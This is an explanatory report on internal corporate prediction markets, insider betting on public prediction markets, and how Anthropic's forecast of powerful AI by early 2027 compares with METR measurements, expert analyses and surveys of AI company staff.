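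Google's leaders sometimes treated the doubts of staff who traded in its prediction market as useful information. For six quarters in a row, Google missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against Google meeting it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz quote another executive joking to a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". The executive then explained that Google had looked into the problem and changed its plans. Google made the hire that quarter.

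Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that Prophit wound down because its founders left and nobody quite knew what to do with it. In 2020, when the pandemic was making planning difficult, another group of employees launched a successor called Gleangen. By December 2021 it had collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, as Schwarz and Taylor wrote in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (2021).

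Gleangen let employees forecast a probability, a date or a number. Anyone could propose a question, and moderators made sure each question had a clear answer. Good forecasters won badges and a place on a leaderboard, and could gain more influence over the consensus.

Google published a calibration chart for the first 200 probability questions, comparing forecasts made one week to six months ahead with the outcomes. Schwarz and Taylor called the market "fairly accurate" but did not give a Brier score or compare its forecasts with managers' forecasts.

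The subjects included COVID-19, engineering milestones and "emerging technology trends". Some of those trends may have involved AI, but neither Schwarz and Taylor nor Astral Codex Ten gives an example of a question about what AI would be able to do. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives paid much attention to the forecasts. The most popular use seemed to be working out when people would have to return to the office.

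### Why companies close or restrict them

Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that Hanson objected to the claim that corporate markets "worked" because the companies in the study had discontinued them. Koch's market, however, was still running in 2013. It is still fair to ask why companies give up a forecasting method that often outperforms their existing one.

Many markets lose their traders. At Google, only 36% of the people who traded in one quarter traded again in the next. Berg and Proebsting often saw a burst of activity when a market opened or a reminder went out, then little until the next reminder. An automated market maker lets people trade during the quiet periods, but it adds no information of its own. Koch kept 97% of its traders from one month to a later one, probably because managers had chosen them and made it clear that the market mattered.

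Managers may also dislike seeing everyone's doubts displayed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, but they could not name it. At Microsoft, Berg reported that some schedule markets undermined management and that the company closed one early. Proebsting had met resistance from middle managers but not from top managers.

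This behaviour may be rational. Senior managers may already know about the problem, in which case the market mainly spreads bad news to everyone else. A project can also fall further behind if the people working on it conclude that it will be late anyway. Berg added that nobody is interested in the forecast when a project is on time, and that people are too busy to look at it when the project is late.

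In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), a comment on Berg's presentation, Hanson found it striking that accurate schedule forecasts had attracted so little interest. Hanson suggested, among other explanations, that bosses read a short estimate as a sign of ability, so managers learn to give early dates. A market that showed the likely date would remove that advantage. This incentive to give early dates could produce a gap between official dates and staff expectations even if everyone privately agreed on the finish date.

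Founders may also object that people carrying out an unusual vision should not have to answer to a crowd's conventional wisdom. Hanson recalls someone making this argument about software in Overcoming Bias' *Grounded Visionaries*. A crowd may underrate an idea that has no precedent, but that is a poor reason to ignore staff on whether a particular piece of software will be ready by June.

The law also limits how companies can use internal markets. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said the questions the company most wanted answered were often too sensitive to ask. If employees bet on a secret acquisition, anyone who saw the price might have inside information and be unable to trade Google shares legally. Google therefore ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Proebsting also ran into sweepstakes laws, which bar organisers from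 rewarding people who control the result.

Employees often control the result they are betting on. An engineer who bets that a product won't ship by June gains if it is late, and might be able to delay it. Berg reported that people at Microsoft feared one person could delay a project into a later period. The temptation was small at Google, where prizes were roughly $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, but it would be much greater if employees could win large sums.

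### What AI developers have published

Among the companies that build the most capable general AI models, only Google has a well-documented internal prediction market. There seem to be no published prices or results from such a market at OpenAI or Anthropic, and none from Google on AI capability. Outsiders therefore cannot use internal markets to tell whether staff at these companies share their leaders' forecasts.

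Staff at an AI company could bet, for example, on whether its best model will complete a fixed set of research tasks without help in the next few months. The company could record its leaders' probability before trading opens, then score both their forecast and the market's. After several such questions, it would begin to learn whose judgement to trust and whether its staff are as optimistic about their own projects as Google's were.

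An internal market on AI capability, including one used for oversight, would face the same difficulties as earlier company markets. The employees who run the tests could affect the result. If the company had public shareholders, a forecast of its next model's performance might count as inside information. Leaders would also have a reason not to open the market, because a leaked price well below the chief executive's stated forecast would embarrass the company.

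### Reading public prices as leaked staff opinion

Without internal prices, outsiders may look to public markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money on events such as AI releases. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model at the time had reached nearly $10 million, and that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. If staff are betting, a sudden change in price might reveal what they know.

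US prosecutors now treat some such bets as crimes. In May 2026 they charged a Google information security engineer, ABC News reported in *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, the engineer allegedly used internal tools to see Google's "Year in Search" rankings for 2025 before publication, then made about $1.2 million from more than 20 contracts on them. The engineer is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and also faces a civil case.

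The engineer's lawyers told a judge in July that they were considering several defences to the allegations, which Law360 called novel (*Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*). In September they asked the court to dismiss the case (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

In another case, prosecutors in April accused a US soldier of using classified information to win more than $400,000 on bets about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026). The following month, Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026) described a case at the accounting firm.

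These cases suggest that public prices sometimes reflect inside information, but not that they reveal staff forecasts of AI capability. The Google engineer allegedly knew rankings that the company had already compiled. Similarly, an employee at an AI company might know next week's launch date and could profit from it without special insight into when AI will match human researchers.

An outsider also usually cannot tell who moved a price. A jump in the odds of a release might come from trades by an engineer who has seen the launch plan, an executive who approved it, or a stranger who has read a rumour.

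A market's price also depends on how its contract is worded. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket saw an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce the following year that it had developed AGI. OpenAI's leaders would decide whether to announce this, so the price partly reflects what traders expect them to say. On Manifold, a site that uses play money, traders thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The prices don't show how many of the traders worked at an AI company.

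Company rules and the threat of prosecution should make prices on public prediction markets even less informative about staff opinion. Intelligize reports that OpenAI bars employees from trades in which inside knowledge gives them an unfair advantage, while some other companies prohibit any bet connected with their business. An OpenAI employee who follows the rule can bet only when they have no important inside information. Employees who break the rule may move prices, but they are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

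## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and most of the time up to that date has now passed. When Greenblatt examined the forecast in November 2025, he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. No published market price shows what Anthropic's staff expect.

### How the date became official

Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He then set timing aside, because the essay was about the five to ten years after such AI exists.

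Anthropic officially adopted the date five months later. Its web summary cited this essay for the sentence beginning "we expect", but Greenblatt noticed that the essay contains no forecast that firm. The submission to the government was more cautious about 2026 and 2027 but stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Clark gave Politico the earlier date in the same month. In *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, a blog post about the interview, Willison wrote that he usually ignores such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he took Clark more seriously because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

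In January 2026, Amodei explained the forecast by arguing that AI gets predictably better at almost every measurable skill as developers add computing power and training tasks, and that this has held for a decade. AI had also begun to write much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. If the trend continued, which he called uncertain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

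Soon afterwards Amodei gave probabilities in a podcast interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years, and had a "50/50" hunch that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. That implies an even chance by early 2028 or early 2029, and so a lower chance by early 2027. But when Patel read out Anthropic's 2025 forecast, Amodei did not withdraw it, though he said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

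Patel asked why, if Amodei believed this, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei replied that he was much surer of the technology than of the revenue, which might follow one, two or even five years later. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But the company has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and if it bought enough for $1 trillion in revenue and earned $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. This answer is reasonable, but it means outsiders can infer little from Anthropic's spending about how firmly its leaders believe in the date.

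In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark forecast a narrower milestone, an AI system able to build its own successor with no people involved. He did not expect it in 2026 but gave it a chance of more than 60% by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he put the chance at 30% by 2027. A system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners at programming and mathematics should be able to do AI research, so Clark's chance of powerful AI by early 2027 ought to have been below 30%.

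| Date | Who | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | Perhaps as early as 2026, perhaps much later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary | Powerful AI | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI | Possibly late 2026 or 2027; definitely by January 2029 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | A "decent chance" within one to two years |
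| Early 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | About 50% within two or three years; 90% within ten |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI that can build its successor alone | 30% by 2027; over 60% by the end of 2028 |

### Turning the definition into a test

Anthropic's submission lists four properties of powerful AI:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
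- It can use everything a person doing digital work uses, such as a mouse, a keyboard, audio, video and the internet.
- It can work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

In his original essay, Amodei gave examples of the intellectual ability he meant: proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. He also specified enough computing power to run millions of copies of the system, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The submission left out this requirement.

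"Matching a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to check, so Greenblatt asked what work such a system could take over. He inferred that it could do virtually all of AI research and development, advancing AI at least as fast as human researchers would. He also inferred that it could do virtually all the remote scientific work of almost any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He took "early 2027" to mean January through April, and he would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously could do none of these things by the start of July.

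He also had to guess the probability, since Anthropic's wording varied. The unqualified statement that powerful AI would exist by January 2029 suggested a probability of about 80% for that date, and so a fairly high one for 18 months earlier. He thought the statement could still be consistent with 25% for the earlier date, but settled on about 50%.

### Why Greenblatt said 6%

Greenblatt relied mainly on measurements by the organisation METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then finds how long a task, in human time, a model can complete half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, had grown exponentially for years. Greenblatt extrapolated it to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, or three hours if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. He thought models would do worse on ordinary engineering work inside an AI company, and guessed that their time horizon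 on such work was about half as long.

Powerful AI by early 2027 would require much faster growth. One argument for this is that AI will speed up its own development. Greenblatt accepted that this would happen eventually, but estimated that making engineers ten times faster would make AI progress only about 70% faster, because progress also depends on other things. Another argument is that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, since a model that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working indefinitely. Greenblatt replied that for powerful AI to arrive by early 2027, this effect would have to appear almost in full within the next two doublings.

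He expected further delays even after AI could handle very long tasks. METR compares models with good engineers, while full automation requires outperforming the best engineers at the hardest tasks. Some of the last missing skills might also be unusually hard to train. He thought going from automated engineering to powerful AI might take another one to four years, though he had some sympathy for the view that the gap would be short.

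### What 2026 should have looked like

Anthropic had published no forecasts for the intervening months, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He began with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in which systems reach roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that real progress was about four months behind the scenario, so 27 months of the scenario's events had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027. To make them fit, he shortened each stage to about 60% of its original length.

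| Month | How much faster research engineers work | What AI can do at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Virtually all research engineering |
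| February 2027 | Not stated | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not stated | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look the way this table describes March 2026, so the two views led to different predictions that people could check within months.

Progress in the spring was much closer to the timeline Greenblatt had written for Anthropic than to his own. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. On the earlier trend, models would have reached 16 hours at the end of the year. Greenblatt proposed halving the time horizon to estimate the figure for a company's own engineering tasks. That gives at least eight hours, about what the table shows for March.

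Reaching the June entry would then have required a tenfold increase in three months, or a doubling about every 27 days. Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the figure for company tasks would be about 32 hours, or four working days, by December. This is a rough guide because METR could not reliably measure anything much longer than 16 hours without new tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from November 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025.

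Engineers' speed is harder to compare. Anthropic research staff estimated in March 2026 that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though the company thought the true figure was lower. Greenblatt privately estimated a gain of 1.7 times for AI research and development as a whole, according to the AI Futures Project. Even that is close to the 1.75 times he had expected for engineers at the end of the year. In the title of a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he wrote that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the fourfold gain were real.

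In April, Greenblatt raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He wrote that he had mainly underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected the time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed about 20 times as long. A model can write tests for such a task, then keep correcting its work until it passes them.

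He had tried this himself on two very large software projects. With one to two hours of written guidance and occasional reminders, AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them. He thought this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

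Clark's forecast came out the following month and covered nearly the same milestone by the same date. Clark gave it a probability of more than 60%, and Greenblatt just under 30%. That gap is much smaller than the one between 50% and 6%, and both forecasters now treat 2028 as more relevant than early 2027.

Clark's evidence supports some of Greenblatt's doubts. He describes a test in which AI systems train small language models to do better on benchmarks. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by people at leading AI companies scored 51%. Clark thought AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but couldn't yet produce radically new ideas. He argued that it may not need to, since most progress comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree largely about how much AI research depends on judgement.

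### How much of the definition AI had met by December 2026

AI has clearly met Amodei's mathematical criterion, which was to prove unsolved theorems. It has proved or helped to prove many, including, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

It has also come close on writing difficult software from scratch. Greenblatt mentions that Claude, almost entirely on its own, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. His experiments suggest that the remaining weakness is the software's quality rather than its size.

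Whether AI can work alone for days or weeks is harder to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of AI agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude remained much weaker at choosing goals.

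There is less evidence on the other properties. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that models had improved from about 15% to 65–70% on a test of computer use, but still weren't reliable enough. Anthropic never said how well powerful AI must control laboratory equipment, so almost any working connection to a robot might count.

The "most disciplines" part of the forecast is the furthest from being met. Amodei was least sure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored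 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Epoch's result is strong evidence that the models it tested are not powerful AI, because a system that can do the vast majority of remote jobs should meet an ordinary employer's standard on at least some of the employer's tasks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, a score of 82% is not far from an employee's, and Epoch's work is only one kind of office work. The result is weaker evidence about unreleased models, which matter because Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would exist, not that the public could use it.

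### What would settle the forecast

The best test of the forecast is whether AI research at Anthropic still needs people in July 2027. Under Greenblatt's standard, people could still settle an occasional trade-off, but AI has not automated the work if progress would slow sharply without them. Anthropic's employees could judge this more easily than anyone else, and their answer would be more useful than another benchmark score. If the company kept its best model private, outsiders might have to wait to find out.

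Epoch's test could help assess the claim about remote jobs. If the best available models still fell short on most of its tasks in July 2027, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. Even if they met the standard on every task, other employers would need to find the same before anyone could conclude that AI can do most remote work.

AI could well automate AI research, which developers have strong reasons to prioritise, while remaining worse than people at biology or law. The forecast would then not be clearly wrong by Greenblatt's test, but the AI would not meet Anthropic's definition, which requires ability across most disciplines. Amodei offered a simpler standard when he told Patel that "everyone in Washington would know it" if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed. He said it did not exist at the time, and the dispute over Epoch's results suggests that it still does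 not.

### AI writing 90% of the code

Amodei also made two forecasts about programming in March 2025, and both are now due. Greenblatt quotes him as saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about AI writing 90% of code, which meant between June and September 2025. Amodei added that within twelve months, by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. He did not say whose code he meant.

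In November 2025 Greenblatt thought that AI had not reached 90%, though he called the situation complicated. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei told Patel soon afterwards that his forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, which is a narrower claim than the forecast's original wording suggests.

Anthropic later published a lower figure, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Both this figure and the earlier one could be right, because engineers also use many throwaway scripts that they never merge, and AI probably wrote a larger share of those. But if the merged share was only somewhat above 80% in May 2026, it is unlikely to have reached 90% by the previous September.

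The 90% forecast therefore came true at Anthropic only on a broad count of code, and it is unclear whether it came true on time. Anthropic's figure for merged code does not show that it came true even eight months late. AI was also not writing essentially all of the company's merged code by March 2026, but Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, so that forecast is hard to call wrong. He was still much closer than someone who expected little change, because AI's share rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months.

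However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how close powerful AI is. Amodei himself called it "a very weak criterion", since engineers also test features, set up computing systems and decide what to build. When he said that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, he estimated that coding models sped up the company's overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

An older forecast shows the same problem. In an interview three years earlier, Amodei had told Patel to expect systems that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that Amodei had been right, but Patel had assumed that such a system could also do much of the work in offices.

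### Amodei, Clark and McCrory on jobs

In May 2025 Amodei made his best-known forecast about work, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (between May 2026 and May 2030). *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei's emphasis has changed since. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

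Clark has sounded less dramatic about the economy. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3% to 5%, against the 20% to 30% that some enthusiasts expect, because the physical world is slow to change. His forecast is compatible with Amodei's, since unemployment can rise in an economy that grows at 4%. Clark also evidently takes the risk to jobs seriously. In May 2026 Axios reported that the institute he heads at Anthropic would publish monthly reports on work as an early warning. The institute also planned to study whether companies and governments could slow the spread of AI in particular industries.

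Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, came closer to contradicting Amodei in July 2026. In an essay drawing on 18 months of the company's research, he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among others. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, or at least not because of AI.

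McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027, and Amodei's runs nearly three years longer. Both would be right if unemployment stayed near 4% until the summer of 2027 and then passed 10% by May 2030. But if McCrory is right, Amodei's forecast becomes less likely, because the early part of Amodei's range is ruled out and unemployment has less time to rise by about six percentage points.

McCrory's forecast could also be right if powerful AI arrives when Anthropic predicts. Amodei has said that companies will need time to adopt powerful AI, so it could exist in early 2027 without affecting unemployment by July.

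Amodei and McCrory differ more in their explanations than in their dates. Amodei has called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". McCrory describes it as a tool that makes skilled people more productive, and notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any single occupation on the US Labor Department's list. Lichtenberg considers the employment data hard to reconcile with Amodei's view. But those data cover AI's effects only up to mid-2026, the very start of Amodei's forecast period, and his view is mostly about later systems. McCrory also allows for a much larger effect if AI begins to automate innovation.

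McCrory and Amodei agree about who is most exposed. McCrory found that hiring of young workers had slowed in the occupations most affected by AI, which fits the part of Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. If the slowdown spread to older workers in those occupations, Amodei's explanation would become more convincing well before 2030.

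## What surveys of AI company staff show

McCrory also co-wrote *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher et al., October 2026), which found that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The paper compares the company's staff with the American public, not with its leaders, but more than 1,300 employees replied, and some of their answers bear on whether they agree with Anthropic's official date for powerful AI.

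### How Anthropic polled its staff

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean-language summary of the paper, describes how Sacher and colleagues collected the answers.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9–12 August 2026 | 11–23 August 2026 |
| Who ran the survey | Anthropic, as an internal poll | Morning Consult, using an online panel that people choose to join |
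| Replies | 1,334, from all departments | 10,980 |
| Weighting | None | By age, sex, race, education, region and income |
| Date in the questions about the future | 2030 | 2027 for half of them, 2030 for the rest |
| If unsure | Could skip the question | Could answer "don't know" |
| Replies used to calculate economic growth | 1,093 | 3,259 |

"Staff" here includes lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. The staff figures are unweighted, so departments with higher response rates are overrepresented relative to their share of the workforce.

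The main findings combine the answers of all these employees without separating managers from the people they manage, or technical staff from everyone else, so they can't measure a gap between leaders and staff. Even if every senior officer replied, their few dozen answers would hardly change an average over 1,334 people. Sacher and colleagues also stress that the answers are not the company's plans or official forecast.

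Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the Americans chose "don't know", and the percentages exclude them. Excluding them cannot explain why staff look so much more optimistic, because counting them as people who do not expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap.

### What the staff expect by 2030

Sacher and colleagues listed eight tasks, ranging from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. They told respondents to ignore whether companies would use AI for the tasks. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today but had very different expectations of future progress.

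| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI will be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' hours |
| Think AI will be capable of four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
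| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The first row gives the share of employees who said they expected such a discovery, but not how confident they were. If every employee put the chance at 60%, all of them could truthfully say they expected it, and the result would be 100%. The 91% is therefore not a probability estimate and can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

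Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ mainly because they have had different experiences with AI. Anthropic's staff use it heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Staff outside technical jobs each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

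But optimists may also be more likely to join AI companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argued. A single poll can't separate the effect of working there from the effect of who applies. Researchers would have to ask new employees the same questions when they arrive and again a year later.

### How the answers became growth rates

Sacher and colleagues reported a median economic growth rate of 17.1%, a figure that no employee gave Anthropic directly. They calculated a rate for each person from that person's other answers.

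They used an economic model that Anthropic had released in September with an interactive page, *What will our economic future look like?* The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In nursing, for instance, AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help draft discharge instructions and may take over charting vital signs. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients are most urgent.

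Five kinds of answer go into the model:

- which tasks AI will be able to do
- how much people will use it
- how much it will do without human help
- how much time it will save
- how long displaced workers will take to find another job

Beliefs about time saved contribute most to the difference between 5.4% and 17.1%. A calculation much simpler than Anthropic's model shows why. Suppose AI helps with half of a person's work. If it halves the time those tasks take, the whole job takes 75% as long, and the person produces 1.33 times as much per hour. If it cuts the time to a quarter, the job takes 62.5% as long, and output per hour rises to 1.6 times. If it cuts the time to a quarter and helps with three quarters of the work, output per hour rises to almost 2.3 times. High answers to several questions therefore produce a much higher growth rate than a high answer to only one.

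An economy doubles in about 13 years at 5.4% annual growth and in under four and a half years at 17.1%. Growth reaches 15% a year in Anthropic's fastest scenario, which the company calls "extreme". That scenario assumes that AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work, does nearly all of it unaided and creates almost no new knowledge work for people. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The median employee's answers imply growth faster than 15% a year, while only about a tenth of the Americans gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

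Time saved on a task may also be a poor guide to growth. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much Anthropic's agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. CTB and Zhou Zhou report that the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. So an employee could accurately report that AI does a task in a quarter of the time and still finish far fewer than four times as many tasks in a week.

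Anthropic acknowledges that the model leaves out government policy, business cycles, disruption in financial markets and very capable robots. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. More than one reviewer thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress, so the growth figures could be too low as well as too high.

Clark, a company co-founder who gave the project direction, has predicted growth of 3% to 5%. The median employee's figure is more than three times as high, but it came from a model, whereas Clark named a rate himself, so the comparison doesn't establish that he and the staff disagree. If staff do expect more growth than he does, that would reverse the usual picture of bullish leaders and doubtful staff.

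### Do staff share the company's date?

In March 2025 Anthropic forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The 91% figure doesn't show whether staff agree, because it includes both employees who expect a Nobel-level discovery next spring and those who expect one at the end of the decade. Such a discovery is also a smaller achievement than powerful AI, since a system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still fall well short of Nobel Prize winners in most other disciplines.

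The remaining 9%, about 120 people if everyone answered the question, don't expect AI to be capable of even one Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic also told the US government that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029, which these employees can hardly believe. The poll therefore shows that a small minority of staff reject the company's forecast.

Employees' answers about their own jobs suggest wider doubt. Greenblatt takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Employees who expected such a system in early 2027 should also expect AI to be able to do nearly all of their desk work by 2030. Yet the average answer was 75% of working hours, and a large minority, perhaps almost half, thought AI would be able to do less than 80% of their current work by then.

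The most likely explanation is that many of these employees expect powerful AI, as Greenblatt defined it, later than Anthropic officially did. This fits his impression that many of Amodei's colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Some employees may instead have jobs that require meeting customers or looking after a building. Others may think that part of their job, such as taking responsibility for a decision, belongs to a person however capable AI becomes. But it would be surprising if such reasons applied to so many people at a software company.

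The growth figures don't show whether respondents agree with the official date, since someone could expect powerful AI in early 2027 and still expect ordinary growth in 2030 because they think companies will be slow to adopt it.

Anthropic could make the poll much more useful by adding one question that gives staff the company's definition of powerful AI and asks for the probability that such AI will exist by a certain date. It could then publish the answers of senior officers, technical staff and everyone else separately.

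### AI company employees in the Chicago Fed study

Employees at AI companies gave a very different growth figure in another survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper released by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026. The survey covered five groups: academic economists, employees of organisations developing the most advanced AI models, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions).

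The median person in every group, including the AI employees, expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. That is faster than the 2.0% typical of medium-term forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters, but not unusual by historical standards.

The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy, Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked how likely each was and what would happen to the economy in each. A task counted as achieved only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

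In the slow scenario, AI can do half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineering, and robots can help in any home or factory. The average economist put the combined chance of the moderate and rapid scenarios at 61.4%.

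Even when they assumed the rapid scenario, the experts as a whole forecast growth of only about 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline.

### Why one figure is 2.5% and the other 17.1%

In the Chicago Fed's study, people gave growth rates directly, whereas Sacher and colleagues derived theirs from a model. Both studies included the American public, so the two methods can be roughly compared. The public's median was 2.5% when people named a growth rate and 5.4% when Anthropic's model calculated one. The two samples also differ, but the method probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

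It may account for even more among AI company staff, because the model turns several high answers into a very high growth rate, so the calculated rates could be too high. The direct answers could also be too low, because someone naming a growth rate may start from the familiar 2% and adjust it too little, without working out what their beliefs about AI imply.

The gap between the two studies comes largely from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than different expectations about AI itself. The Chicago Fed's experts arrived at about 4% after assuming AI that surpasses people at most tasks, including physical ones. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% without highly capable robots. Economists in the Chicago Fed study pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, government responses and shortages of infrastructure. Anthropic's extreme scenario assumes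 that companies adopt AI quickly, and its model omits government responses.

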